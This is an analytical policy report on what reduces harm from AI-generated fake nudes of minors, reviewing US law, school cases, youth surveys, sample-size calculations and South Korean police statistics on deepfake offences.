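# What Reduces Harm from AI-Generated Intimate Images of Minors and Classmates: The Evidence

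## The images, the measures against them, and what counts as less harm

An AI-generated intimate image is a nude or sexual picture or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with artificial intelligence without that person's consent. Journalists often call these images "deepfake nudes" or "deepfake pornography". In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, their map of the technology behind these images, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report that campaigners dislike the second term because "pornography" suggests that the person agreed to take part. If the person is under 18, the image may also count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is subject to much stricter law.

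AI-generated fake nudes came to public notice in December 2017, when Reddit users made them of famous women. Celebrities were convenient targets because a good fake then required many clear photographs of the same face, but one photograph is now enough. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a large anonymous forum, found that most of the people targeted there were not celebrities. *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, by the news outlet Indicator, maps 88 known school cases in 28 countries.

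Governments, schools and companies have tried criminal law, school discipline, pressure on the app stores and payment firms that image-generation tools depend on, removal of images through reporting and matching, and safeguards inside image models. It is hard to establish whether any of these measures reduces the number of children harmed, partly because they act at different points in a case and on different people.

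### How a school case runs

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, put ordinary photographs of female classmates through a nudify tool, an app, website or chatbot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The fake images spread through peer messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that the girls never used the tool, so parental controls on their own phones would not have protected them.

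*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), which draws on 52 interviews with police officers, platform staff, legislators, victims and others, describes much the same course of events in American schools. The maker, in reported cases mostly a boy, starts with a photograph he takes himself or copies from a social media account or the school's website. He then finds a tool that produces a realistic fake within minutes. In a survey covered by Education Week (2025), 71 percent of the young people who had made such images said they found the technology on social media, and 53 percent through a search engine, though these percentages are rough because the group was small. The maker shows the fake to friends, often in a private chat, and they pass it on. Eventually a girl in the picture or an adult hears of it, and the school, the parents and sometimes the police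 have to decide what to do.

That last step can go badly wrong. Hollingsworth (2026), in *AP report*, describes how fake nudes spread through a Louisiana middle school in autumn 2025. The authorities eventually charged two boys, but by then the school had expelled one of the girls for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images.

Pfefferkorn's interviewees said that some pupils make these images because they think it is funny, others do it to bully, and a few go on to mass production or blackmail. Some may suppose that a tool sold openly must be legal, though in one survey that Pfefferkorn cites, a large majority of under-18s knew that it is not.

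### Classmates, adult offenders and forum traders

An FBI public warning describes both teenagers who alter classmates' pictures and a North Carolina child psychiatrist who used a web-based AI application to turn photographs of clothed children into sexual images. The psychiatrist was sentenced to 40 years in prison for this and for other sexual exploitation of a minor. The two kinds of maker have little in common beyond the software. A classmate knows the girl, has no special skill and is a child himself, so a head teacher can intervene. An adult offender may want images for his own use, to trade or to use against the child. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American tipline for such material, has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude and the offender made a fake one to blackmail the child for more.

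The two kinds of image also differ in the skill needed to make them. Pfefferkorn notes that a made-to-order picture of a specific abuse scene still takes some technical knowledge, while a nudify tool takes none. Offenders with that knowledge can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without an operator monitoring them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) gives some idea of the wider trade. The foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, assessed 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. A fake that never leaves a class chat is unlikely to appear in that count.

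Forum traders post, request and swap fakes in public or semi-public communities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted 12,151 contributors and 104,418 posts in the fakes section of one forum. The forum's rules allow only pictures of adults with some public profile, so a rise or fall in activity there is weak evidence about what thirteen-year-olds are doing.

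The categories overlap. Prosecutors in Texas charged a fifth-grade teacher with using AI to make sexual images of his own students, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that forum users now target friends and acquaintances as well as strangers. The distinction still matters for policy because expulsion may keep a boy away from the girl he humiliated but would not affect a forum trader.

### Where each measure acts

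Ding and colleagues sort the technology into 11 categories that serve five roles: creation, distribution, discovery, infrastructure and payment. The five measures similarly apply at different stages of a school case.

| Measure | Step it targets | Whom or what it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Before the image exists, through fear of punishment; after discovery, through prosecution | Pupils who do not expect anyone to call the police; offenders abroad |
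| School discipline | The decision to make or share; the school's response | Anyone outside the school |
| Pressure on app stores, advertisers and payment firms | Finding the tool and paying for it | Makers who already have a tool, or who run a model on their own computer |
| Safeguards in image models | Making the image | Tools built for nudifying; open-weight models that users have altered |
| Reporting and hash-matching | Sharing and re-sharing | The first viewers; images that nobody reports |

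Hash-matching, in the last row, compares a short digital fingerprint computed from each new upload, called a hash, against a list of fingerprints of known abusive images. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, the older cryptographic hashes fail to match if a single pixel changes. Perceptual hashes still match after resizing and light filters, but produce slightly more false matches. With either kind, a newly made nude is not on any list, so someone has to report it before any platform can recognise a copy.

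Legislators have mostly targeted individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on these images and found only 5 that explicitly target technology companies. Minnesota has since passed another, which forbids the owner of a site or app to let users nudify a picture. Ding and colleagues argue that punishing individuals while the tools stay available cannot prevent abuse at scale, but they base this on how the trade is structured and do not measure the effects of individual penalties.

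### The Take It Down Act and the older law on images of minors

The main federal statute, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), has two halves, a crime and a duty to remove.

Since 19 May 2025, it has been a crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. The Act defines this as an intimate image, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the person depicted is a minor, prosecutors must also prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years if the person depicted is a minor and two years if they are an adult. Threatening to publish a forgery of a minor carries up to 30 months.

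The Act does not make it an offence to create or keep such an image. Its offences depend on publishing, a word Congress left undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, notes that a court could decide that a message to one other person is not publication, although one federal court, ruling on a different section of the same underlying statute, has counted direct messages. This uncertainty matters a great deal in school cases, where the first share is often a private message.

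The removal duty took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a signed request with enough information to find the image. The platform must take the image down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' own content, and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email and broadband providers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, has warned that it can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). Its guide for businesses lists messaging and gaming services among the platforms covered, and its template warning letter extends the duty to nudify services.

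The Take It Down Act's removal provisions refer only to "intimate visual depictions", while its criminal provisions distinguish authentic depictions from digital forgeries. A court might therefore conclude that platforms need not remove AI fakes. The Congressional Research Service describes that reading but also gives reasons for the opposite one, and the FTC treats fakes as covered.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is separate from NCMEC's Take It Down service, as the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* explains. The service is free and helps people remove intimate images of themselves from before they turned 18. The two can work together, since the FTC encourages platforms to hash what they remove and share the hashes of minors' images with the service so that other platforms can block copies.

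Older federal law covers some conduct that the Take It Down Act does not. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* on the sexual exploitation of children, "child pornography" (the statutory name for CSAM) includes a picture altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Federal law punishes making, sharing and possessing such material, and the Take It Down Act's crime does not apply to it. "Sexually explicit conduct" includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area, but not simple nudity. The FBI's warning describes teenagers' fake nudes of classmates as CSAM without qualification, but in a contested case a court would have to decide whether the particular picture meets the test. A picture that falls short may still come under the Take It Down Act if someone published it, because that Act's definition of an intimate image includes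 nudity.

A recent ruling does not change this. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), that the Constitution protects possession at home of obscene AI images of children who do not exist. Nobody in that case could link the images to an actual child. The opinion notes that the Supreme Court has treated altered photographs of real children separately because they "implicate the interests of real children", and a fake nude of a classmate belongs in that category.

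### Four levels at which to judge a measure

The weakest evidence of reduced harm is that somebody acted. Ding and colleagues report that a watchdog, the Tech Transparency Project, found 55 apps that could nudify images in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and that the two companies then removed dozens. Deleted advertisements and criminal charges are equally weak evidence. They show effort but not whether harm fell, and a replacement app may appear the next week.

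The next kind of evidence is intermediate results, such as traffic to the tools, the hours a platform takes to remove an image, or the share of pupils who tell a researcher they would never make one. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 nudify services in September 2023. A steep fall in that figure would be welcome, but it combines adults with children, and curious visitors with people who made an image. Stated intentions have a different weakness, since a pupil who has just sat through a lesson knows which answer the teacher wants.

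Prevalence is the share of a population that has been a victim, or has made or shared an image, in a stated period. Surveys can estimate it, but tipline totals, which newspapers often use for this purpose, cannot. The National Association of Attorneys General puts NCMEC's reports connected with generative AI at roughly 4,700 in 2023 and 400,000 by 2025, of which NCMEC could act on some 182,000. Hollingsworth gives 440,000 for the first half of 2025 alone, so the published figures disagree. The reports include typed requests that may have produced no picture, and their number rises when companies look harder. For example, OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports in one part of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier.

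Victim outcomes are whether the person in the picture becomes less distressed, whether she stays in school and feels safe there, whether the image stops circulating, and whether anyone helped her. In the Louisiana case the authorities brought charges, which counts as success if the measure is action taken, but a victim lost her place at school. Conversely, a school that teaches pupils how to report may well record more cases the following year, even if its pupils made fewer images and its staff treated the girls better.

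### Counterfactual and displacement

Claiming that a measure worked means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, and most bad claims about these measures get that estimate wrong. A common mistake is to overlook displacement, which is when the same activity moves to another site, tool or country.

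To measure the effect of closing a site, researchers need to count images made on other sites and estimate how many people would have made without the closure. Suppose people make 1,000 fake images a month on Site A, which is steady, and 400 on Site B, which is growing and would reach 500 by spring. The police close Site A, and by spring people are making 1,100 images a month on Site B. Without the closure, the spring total would have been 1,500, so the closure prevented 400 images a month and displaced 600 to Site B. Counting only Site A would overstate the reduction as 1,000, while comparing the combined totals before and after would understate it as 300 because Site B was already growing. The estimate of 400 assumes that nobody moved to a third site that the researchers did not count.

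Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied posting on three other sites after a large site for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. They estimated how many fakes users would have posted on the three sites without these events. They based the estimate on the volume of other sexual content there, reasoning that a general change in traffic would affect both. Users posted more fakes than estimated. The vote and the closure came too close together to separate their effects, so the study treated them as a single shock. Its counts of forum posts also leave out any picture that stayed in a class chat.

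## Surveys of young people: how common it is and whether the rate is changing

The most credible American surveys suggest that about 4 to 6 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds know that someone has made a fake nude of them, and that 1 or 2 percent admit to making one of somebody else. Other published figures range from 8 to 55 percent, partly because the researchers asked different questions. No survey yet shows that a law or a platform rule has changed the rate, and most of the samples are too small to have detected anything but a very large drop.

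### What the surveys asked

Much of the evidence comes from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) is based on an online survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, conducted between 27 September and 7 October 2024. Six percent said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had used technology to create deepfake nudes of them. The rate was the same among the 724 respondents under 18. Thirteen percent personally knew someone who had been a target as a minor.

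Thorn also surveys 9- to 17-year-olds every year. *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that in the November 2023 wave, 11 percent of 1,040 children said that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Another 10 percent preferred not to answer. Thorn's press release (2024) describes children who "know of cases", but its later reports describe what children believed or thought their classmates had done, which is a weaker claim. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (Thorn, 2026) covers the latest wave, from 12 November to 1 December 2025. Thorn asked the 657 teenagers in that sample the personal question from 2024, word for word, and 4 percent said yes. Seven percent had seen a fake nude of another child, and 13 percent were not sure whether they had.

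*Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17, carried out in late November and early December 2025 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media and technology. It uses a much wider definition, which covers any sexual or nude picture or video that someone made or altered with AI, including pictures of cartoon characters, strangers, celebrities and the teenagers themselves. Eight percent had made such material and 44 percent had seen it. Of those who had seen it, 24 percent had seen a picture of themselves or of someone they knew. This is about 11 percent of all the teenagers surveyed, and about 5 percent of all the teenagers had seen a picture of themselves. The press release (Common Sense Media, 2026) does not say that the 24 percent is a share of only those who had seen such material, so "almost a quarter" reads as if it meant a quarter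 of all teenagers.

*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), an online survey of 557 English-speaking Americans aged 13 to 17, found far higher rates. Of the respondents, 55.3 percent said they had created at least one image with a nudify tool, and 36.3 percent said that someone had made an image of them without their consent. Steel asked about both consensual and non-consensual use and does not describe the 55.3 percent as non-consensual, so that figure may include pictures that teenagers made of themselves or of a willing partner, and it is not the share who have made a fake nude of a classmate.

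Two more figures circulate widely. Common Sense Media cites a 2025 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, in which 12 percent of high-school students had heard of people sharing such images of someone associated with their school. UNICEF, ECPAT (a network of groups that campaign against the sexual exploitation of children) and INTERPOL estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries were victims in a single year. Calculating a rate from that total requires dividing it by the number of children in those countries.

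| Survey | Sample | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2023 | 1,040 aged 9–17 | Friends or classmates had ever made AI nudes of other children | 11% |
| Thorn, 2024 | 1,200 aged 13–20 | Someone had ever made one of the respondent | 6% |
| Thorn, 2024 | 1,200 aged 13–20 | Respondent had ever made one of someone else | 2% (1% of under-18s) |
| Thorn, 2025 | 657 aged 13–17 | Someone had ever made one of the respondent | 4% |
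| Thorn, 2025 | 657 aged 13–17 | Respondent had ever made one of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,314 aged 13–17 | Respondent had ever made any AI sexual content, fictional characters included | 8% |
| Steel, 2026 | 557 aged 13–17 | Someone had made one of the respondent without consent | 36.3% |
| Steel, 2026 | 557 aged 13–17 | Respondent had made at least one image with a nudify tool | 55.3% |

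### Why the figures lie so far apart

Survey questions about other people's experiences measure how far news travels. If one girl in a school of 1,000 is a victim and everyone hears of it, 0.1 percent of pupils are victims and the other 99.9 percent know of a case. The 11, 12 and 13 percent figures therefore cannot show how many victims there are, and any false rumours also count towards them.

Much of the gap between the Thorn and Common Sense Media surveys in the share of young people who had made such content comes from whose images each survey counted. Thorn asked about deepfake nudes "of someone else". Common Sense Media did not restrict the question, and among teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51 percent said that it showed fictional characters. Among those who had made it, 24 percent of boys and 17 percent of girls had made content of themselves.

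The surveys also cover different periods. Thorn and Common Sense Media asked whether something had *ever* happened, so a 17-year-old's answer covers everything since childhood. The estimate for the 11 countries covers one year. For the same children, a one-year rate is lower than a lifetime rate unless every victim was victimized in the past year.

Thorn and Common Sense Media both recruited through the research firm Burson, from online panels that people choose to join. A parent had to agree before the child took part, and in the Common Sense survey the child answered on a device handed over by the parent. Burson weighted the results to match the census by age, gender, race, region and similar traits, but weighting cannot remove every difference between families who join panels and those who don't. A child using a parent's device may well hide things. Joke answers can have the opposite effect,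 inflating the rate of a rare behaviour. If two respondents in a hundred tick "yes" as a joke, a true rate of 2 percent comes out at about 4. Burson removed 136 people from the Common Sense survey for failing attention checks, but nobody knows how many people answering falsely pass them. Both surveys of late 2025 found that roughly one teenager in 20 or 25 is a victim, but because they share a recruiter and a method, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys would be.

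None of this fully explains why Steel's numbers are so much higher than the others. Images made with consent might explain the higher rate of makers, but not the higher rate of victims, because the victim question was specifically about images made without consent. In a class of 30, Steel's rate would mean 11 victims and Thorn's would mean one or two. Common Sense Media found that 8 percent were makers, about a seventh of Steel's figure, even though its definition was at least as broad as using a nudify tool.

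A rough calculation also counts against the higher rate. Suppose that every teenager knows ten others well and that victims are evenly spread. If 36 percent of teenagers were victims, 99 percent of teenagers would have at least one victim among those ten. In Thorn's 2024 survey, only 12 percent of under-18s personally knew someone who had been a target. Thorn's own 6 percent rate also gives a higher figure than that, about 46 percent. The gap would be narrower if victims kept quiet, if they were concentrated in a few schools, where one boy may target dozens of girls, or if some "yes" answers were false. But secrecy would have to be nearly total for a 36 percent rate to fit the survey result. Steel calls the study exploratory, and until someone finds the same rate in another sample, 4 to 6 percent is the better guide.

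In school cases the victims are mostly girls, yet in Thorn's 2025 wave 5 percent of boys and 2 percent of girls said someone had made a fake of them. In 2024 the highest rate among under-18s was 10 percent, for boys aged 13 and 14, which is about 15 boys. Blackmailers do target boys, and girls may be less likely to find out about a fake, but careless answers from young boys would produce the same pattern. The surveys also disagree about who makes the fakes. In Thorn's 2025 wave, 3 percent of girls and 1 percent of boys said they had made one, while Common Sense Media found 4 percent of girls and 11 percent of boys. Each percentage represents only a handful of people, so the differences between groups in these surveys are very unreliable.

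Fowler reports in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* that Supreet Mann, the lead researcher at Common Sense Media, thinks the true figures could be higher because teenagers hesitate to admit such things. Participants in later focus groups said the numbers matched what they saw or seemed low, but there were only ten participants, and teenagers can misjudge what their peers do. Thorn suggests that such misperceptions may be one reason more children think their classmates make these images than report any personal experience of them.

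A firmer reason to expect an undercount is that some victims don't know a fake nude of them exists. Of the 24 people in the 2024 survey who admitted making a fake nude of someone, 27 percent told Thorn they had never shown it to anyone. The people in those pictures probably don't know about them and would answer "no". Better reporting could therefore raise the survey rate, as it can raise a school's count of cases, because more victims would find out.

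### Who makes them, and what they think the law says

Almost all the direct survey evidence on why young people make these images comes from those 24 makers, as do the percentages given earlier for how makers found the technology. Sixty-two percent of them had made a picture of an adult, and 36 percent (about nine people) had made one of a minor. Three-quarters had made pictures of women or girls. Sixty-five percent had shared the result in some way, and 30 percent had shared it with people at their school.

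Young people who had made these images described varied motives to Thorn in their own words. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him. A 15-year-old boy was curious what it would look like, and an 18-year-old woman did it on a dare. Others mentioned sexual pleasure or pressure from friends. This fits what police officers and others told Pfefferkorn about pupils who do it as a joke or to bully. It would be a mistake to put percentages on these motives. But if curiosity and dares are common, many makers are acting on impulse, and penalties work best on people who stop to think about them.

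Ignorance of the law is a popular explanation for why minors make deepfake nudes of each other. In 2024 Thorn asked all 1,200 respondents to its survey whether it was legal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of another minor. Eighty percent said it was illegal and 19 percent said it was legal. Among under-18s, 78 percent said it was illegal and 20 percent said it was legal. Those who said it was legal were wrong, at least about images explicit enough to meet the federal definition.

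I would not read the 80 percent as legal knowledge, however.

Seventy-three percent also said it was illegal for a minor to make such a picture of an adult, though Thorn notes that no federal law covered fake nudes of adults at the time. The respondents seem to have assumed that whatever they thought was wrong was also illegal. Eighty-four percent said that these images harm the person in them. Among the teenagers in the Common Sense survey who had seen AI sexual content, 82 percent said that making it without permission should be illegal, although 23 percent also thought it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

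Most young people already disapprove and believe that the police could take an interest. A campaign that only says it is a crime would tell about a fifth of them something new. The important question is whether that fifth includes most of the makers, and 24 makers are too few to answer it.

### Has the rate changed?

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a pair of Thorn surveys with identical wording. In autumn 2024, before the Take It Down Act, 6 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds said someone had made a fake nude of them. In late 2025, six months after the Act made publishing one a federal crime, 4 percent did. This difference may not reflect a real decline of a third.

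The fall could be due to chance alone. If both samples were random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change would run from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 4.3 points, and weighting widens it. The share of under-18s who admitted making an image rose from 1 percent in 2024 to 2 percent in 2025, or from about 7 teenagers to about 13. Thorn describes the two figures as similar, but it compares the 2025 teenagers with the whole 2024 sample, which included people up to the age of 20.

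The fall is also too large to be a plausible effect of the law. Thorn asked whether this had *ever* happened, so a victim in 2024 should still answer yes in 2025. If nobody had made a new fake after the first survey, the rate would have fallen only as 17-year-olds turned 18 and younger children with no such history took their place, which replaces about a fifth of the age group each year. After 13 months, 6 percent would have become about 4.7 percent, but Thorn measured 4 percent. Allowing for rounding, a complete halt to the abuse could just about account for that, but nobody believes the abuse stopped completely.

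A likelier explanation is a difference between the two surveys. The 2024 questionnaire covered only deepfakes, sextortion and online solicitation, while the 2025 question was part of Thorn's broad yearly survey. That yearly survey has given lower estimates of sextortion than Thorn's separate research, and Thorn lists respondents' ages and question order among the possible reasons. Almost every measure in the yearly survey also fell between 2024 and 2025. The share of children who said another user had bullied them fell from 36 to 29 percent, and the share who had reshared someone else's nude fell from 10 to 3 percent. The Act covers resharing nudes but not ordinary bullying. Because so many measures fell together, the cause is probably something general, such as a change in who answered or in how children behave online.

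No other data show a trend. The 2023 question was about classmates and the 2025 question was about the respondent, so the 11 percent and 4 percent figures can't be compared to measure change. Common Sense Media asked teenagers whether they had seen pornography in both 2023 and 2025 (73 and then 74 percent had), but it has no earlier results for its questions on AI content. Thorn, Common Sense Media and Steel all finished their fieldwork before the Act's removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. If Thorn keeps to its schedule, it ran its first survey after that date in November 2026 and will publish the results in mid-2027.

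### How large a survey would have to be

That wave is unlikely to settle the matter either, because of its size. Researchers usually want 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that if the rate has really changed by a given amount, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and if nothing has changed, they have only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For two independent surveys of equal size, the number of respondents needed in each is approximately

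n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate before and p₂ the rate after. The two constants come from the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power. For a fall from 6 percent to 3 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.0564 + 0.0291 = 0.0855, the squared difference is 0.0009, and n is 7.84 × 95, or about 745. Smaller changes are much harder to see because the difference is squared.

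| Rate before | Rate after | Respondents needed in each wave |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (victims) | 3% | 745 |
| 6% (victims) | 4% | 1,860 |
| 6% (victims) | 4.8% | 5,600 |
| 2% (makers) | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% (makers) | 1.6% | 17,300 |

These are the minimum sample sizes for random samples. If weighting inflates the variance by 30 percent, a moderate assumption for a panel with quotas, every sample size rises by 30 percent, and detecting a halving of the rate would take about 970 respondents.

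Thorn's 2024 survey of 1,200 people and Common Sense Media's survey of 1,314 teenagers are each large enough to detect a halving in the number of victims, if the two organisations repeat them with the same questions. Thorn's yearly survey of 657 teenagers is slightly too small. All three are far short of the 5,600 respondents needed to detect a fall of one fifth, which would be a very good result for any law. Criminal penalties and school discipline act directly on the people who make the images, but changes in their number are harder to detect, and a survey would need 2,300 teenagers in each wave to show that half of them had stopped.

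Asking about the past year instead of a lifetime would show any effect of a new law sooner, but it would also lower the starting rate. If a third of the 6 percent were victims within the past year, the starting rate would be 2 percent, and detecting a halving would again take 2,300 respondents per wave.

A simple before-and-after comparison also can't show what would have happened without a law. Researchers could estimate this by comparing states that passed a law with states that did not, before and after, but that requires four groups of respondents and adds random error. If the rate fell from 6 percent to 3 percent in states with a law and stayed at 6 percent in the others, detecting the difference would take about 1,730 teenagers in each group, or nearly 7,000 interviews in total. Detecting a fall of one fifth would take about 47,000 interviews in total.

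## Police and court records: what happened where offences were created or enforced

Police counts do not depend on a sample, so they can show a change within weeks, which a yearly survey of a thousand teenagers cannot. But they miss every case that nobody reports to the police, and how many they miss varies over time. South Korea illustrates both points, because its police published counts before, during and after a national crackdown on sexual deepfakes. Reports rose about twelvefold, fell by more than four-fifths within six weeks, climbed again, and then dropped by about a quarter between 2025 and 2026. Police have credited their own work for the falls, but only the 2026 fall could plausibly be due to deterrence, and other explanations fit it too.

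### What South Korea changed

In 2020, South Korea made it a crime to turn someone's picture into a sexual image against their will, but only if the maker intended to distribute it. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for Gyeonggi province's foundation for women and families, summarises an analysis of 124 early judgments. Convictions in those cases often depended on that intent.

Cases at universities came to light in August 2024. Unconfirmed lists of schools with victims then spread online, and according to ABC News many girls and women took their photographs off social media. Police began a special crackdown on 28 August. On 16 October an amendment removed the need to prove intent to distribute and raised the maximum sentence. It also made possessing or viewing such images a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, as Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* (2025)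 reports.

The new possession offence changed the law less for pictures of children than for pictures of adults. In September 2024, before the amendment, a police official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* pointed out that buying or possessing sexual exploitation material of minors already carried at least a year in prison. For a boy with a fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate, the main change that autumn was a greater chance of being investigated by police.

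### Counting the Korean cases

Police releases use different periods and definitions, but the counts can be lined up by the day.

| Period | Reports or offences | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | 180 | 0.5 |
| January–July 2024 | 297 | 1.4 |
| 1–27 August 2024 | 148 | 5.5 |
| 28 August–25 September 2024 | 367 | 12.7 |
| Peak week, 7–13 September 2024 | 123 | 17.6 |
| 26 September–25 October 2024 | 152 | 5.1 |
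| 26 October–28 November 2024 | 130 | 3.8 |
| January–October 2025 | 1,603 | 5.3 |
| January–October 2026 | 1,176 | 3.9 |

The figures for 2023 and early 2024 come from Gong (2024), *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*. Police usually give 1.85 reports a day as the level before the crackdown, but that average obscures a rise that had already begun. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* gives a total of 812 reports for the year by the end of the crackdown's first month, 367 of them from that month. That leaves 445 reports before 28 August, including 148 in August. Reporting had therefore roughly quadrupled before the crackdown began.

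Police received 17.57 reports a day at the September peak and 2.86 a day in late October, or about 20 in one week, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year*. Reports averaged 3.8 a day over the next five weeks, based on The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. That article gives 649 cases as the total for January to November, which cannot be right because police had already received 964 by 25 October. The 649 cases seem to cover only the 93 days from 28 August to 28 November, since that works out to the 6.98 reports a day the article gives for the crackdown.

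News stories also disagree on the total for the following year, November 2024 to October 2025. Most cite 1,553 deepfake offences and a few cite 1,827. According to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), the smaller total covers the offence of making or sharing false sexual images, and the larger one adds 274 cases that police filed as child sexual exploitation material because the person depicted was a minor. The larger total is better for this report because it includes those 274 cases. The Korea Herald says that police counted such cases in both categories, but the four categories in the release add up to the overall total of 4,413, so an overlap would mean that police had counted some cases twice in that total.

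The same distinction explains an apparent inconsistency in the newest release, described in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026). The release gives 1,603 offences for the first ten months of 2025, more than the 1,553 for a twelve-month period that includes them. The 1,603 must therefore use the wider definition. Subtracting it from the wider twelve-month total of 1,827 leaves 224 offences for November and December 2024, or 3.7 a day, close to the 3.8 a day in the table.

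Under the wider definition, offences fell by 27 percent between the first ten months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Under the narrower one, the daily rate fell by 21 percent between the two yearly crackdowns. But the 2026 rate is still nearly three times the rate of early 2024, before the public alarm.

Arrest totals are harder to use. Police arrested 963 people in the first crackdown, from August 2024 to March 2025, and 1,438 for deepfake offences between November 2024 and October 2025. The two periods overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a Korean newspaper story, gives 419 for January to July 2026. That is about 60 a month, half the earlier pace, although offences fell by only a quarter. Arrests may lag behind reports, the two counts may cover different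 suspects, or police may have solved a smaller share of cases. A single investigation can also add many arrests to the total. In the latest crackdown, police arrested a man who had sold fakes of customers' acquaintances from 2023 until February 2026, about 18 months after the first crackdown began. They then arrested 112 men who had sent him photographs and bought the results.

### Three explanations for the same fall

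Every police count is the product of three numbers:

recorded offences = incidents × share that reach the police × share of those that police record

Police publish only the number of offences they record. If, to use invented percentages, 12.5 percent of incidents reached the police in 2025 and officers recorded 80 percent of those, the 1,603 recorded offences would imply 16,030 incidents. The fall to 1,176 offences in 2026 could then reflect fewer incidents, a smaller share reported, a smaller share recorded, or some combination of these.

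| Story | Incidents | Share reaching police | Share recorded | Recorded offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2025 | 16,030 | 12.5% | 80% | 1,603 |
| Deterrence works | 11,760 | 12.5% | 80% | 1,176 |
| Media attention fades, abuse is steady | 16,030 | 9.2% | 80% | 1,176 |
| Media attention fades, abuse grows | 20,000 | 7.35% | 80% | 1,176 |
| Detection improves, abuse falls further | 9,800 | 15% | 80% | 1,176 |

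The recorded fall of 27 percent is therefore compatible with either a 39 percent fall or a 25 percent rise in abuse. Better detection can also produce a recorded fall by itself. If officers seize a seller's customer list in 2025 and open a file for every old order on it, that year's count includes a backlog, and the next year's count looks lower even if nobody has stopped buying.

Public attention best explains the rise and fall in police reports in autumn 2024, because abuse itself cannot plausibly have grown twelvefold between July and mid-September and then almost vanished by late October. Many victims probably reported older images once they had heard the news and checked. Complaints to a government ombudsman about digital sex crimes rose from 35 in August 2023 to 213 in August 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Please Delete Deepfake Pornography*. The national support centre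 helped 781 victims of deepfakes in 2024 up to 25 August, and about 1,000 more in the remaining four months. The new law seems unlikely to have caused the fall, because reports were already averaging under six a day in the three weeks or so before the October low, and most of that period came before the amendment. Police nonetheless credited "active arrest efforts" for the slowdown.

Detection and the wider scope of the law probably account for much of the higher level in 2025. Police attributed that year's rise partly to the amendment, which had made more conduct criminal. A year later they attributed the fall to tougher punishment and the government's wider response. Both could be true, since a broader offence adds cases at once and may deter people later. But because this explanation fits both a rise and a fall, neither change tests it.

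Deterrence has the most support in 2026, when the count fell even though police opened more than three times as many undercover operations as in the previous year, which should have raised it. *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* (장, 2026) reports that police argued in June that the public now regards the offence as certain to be punished. Police offered no survey of potential offenders to support this.

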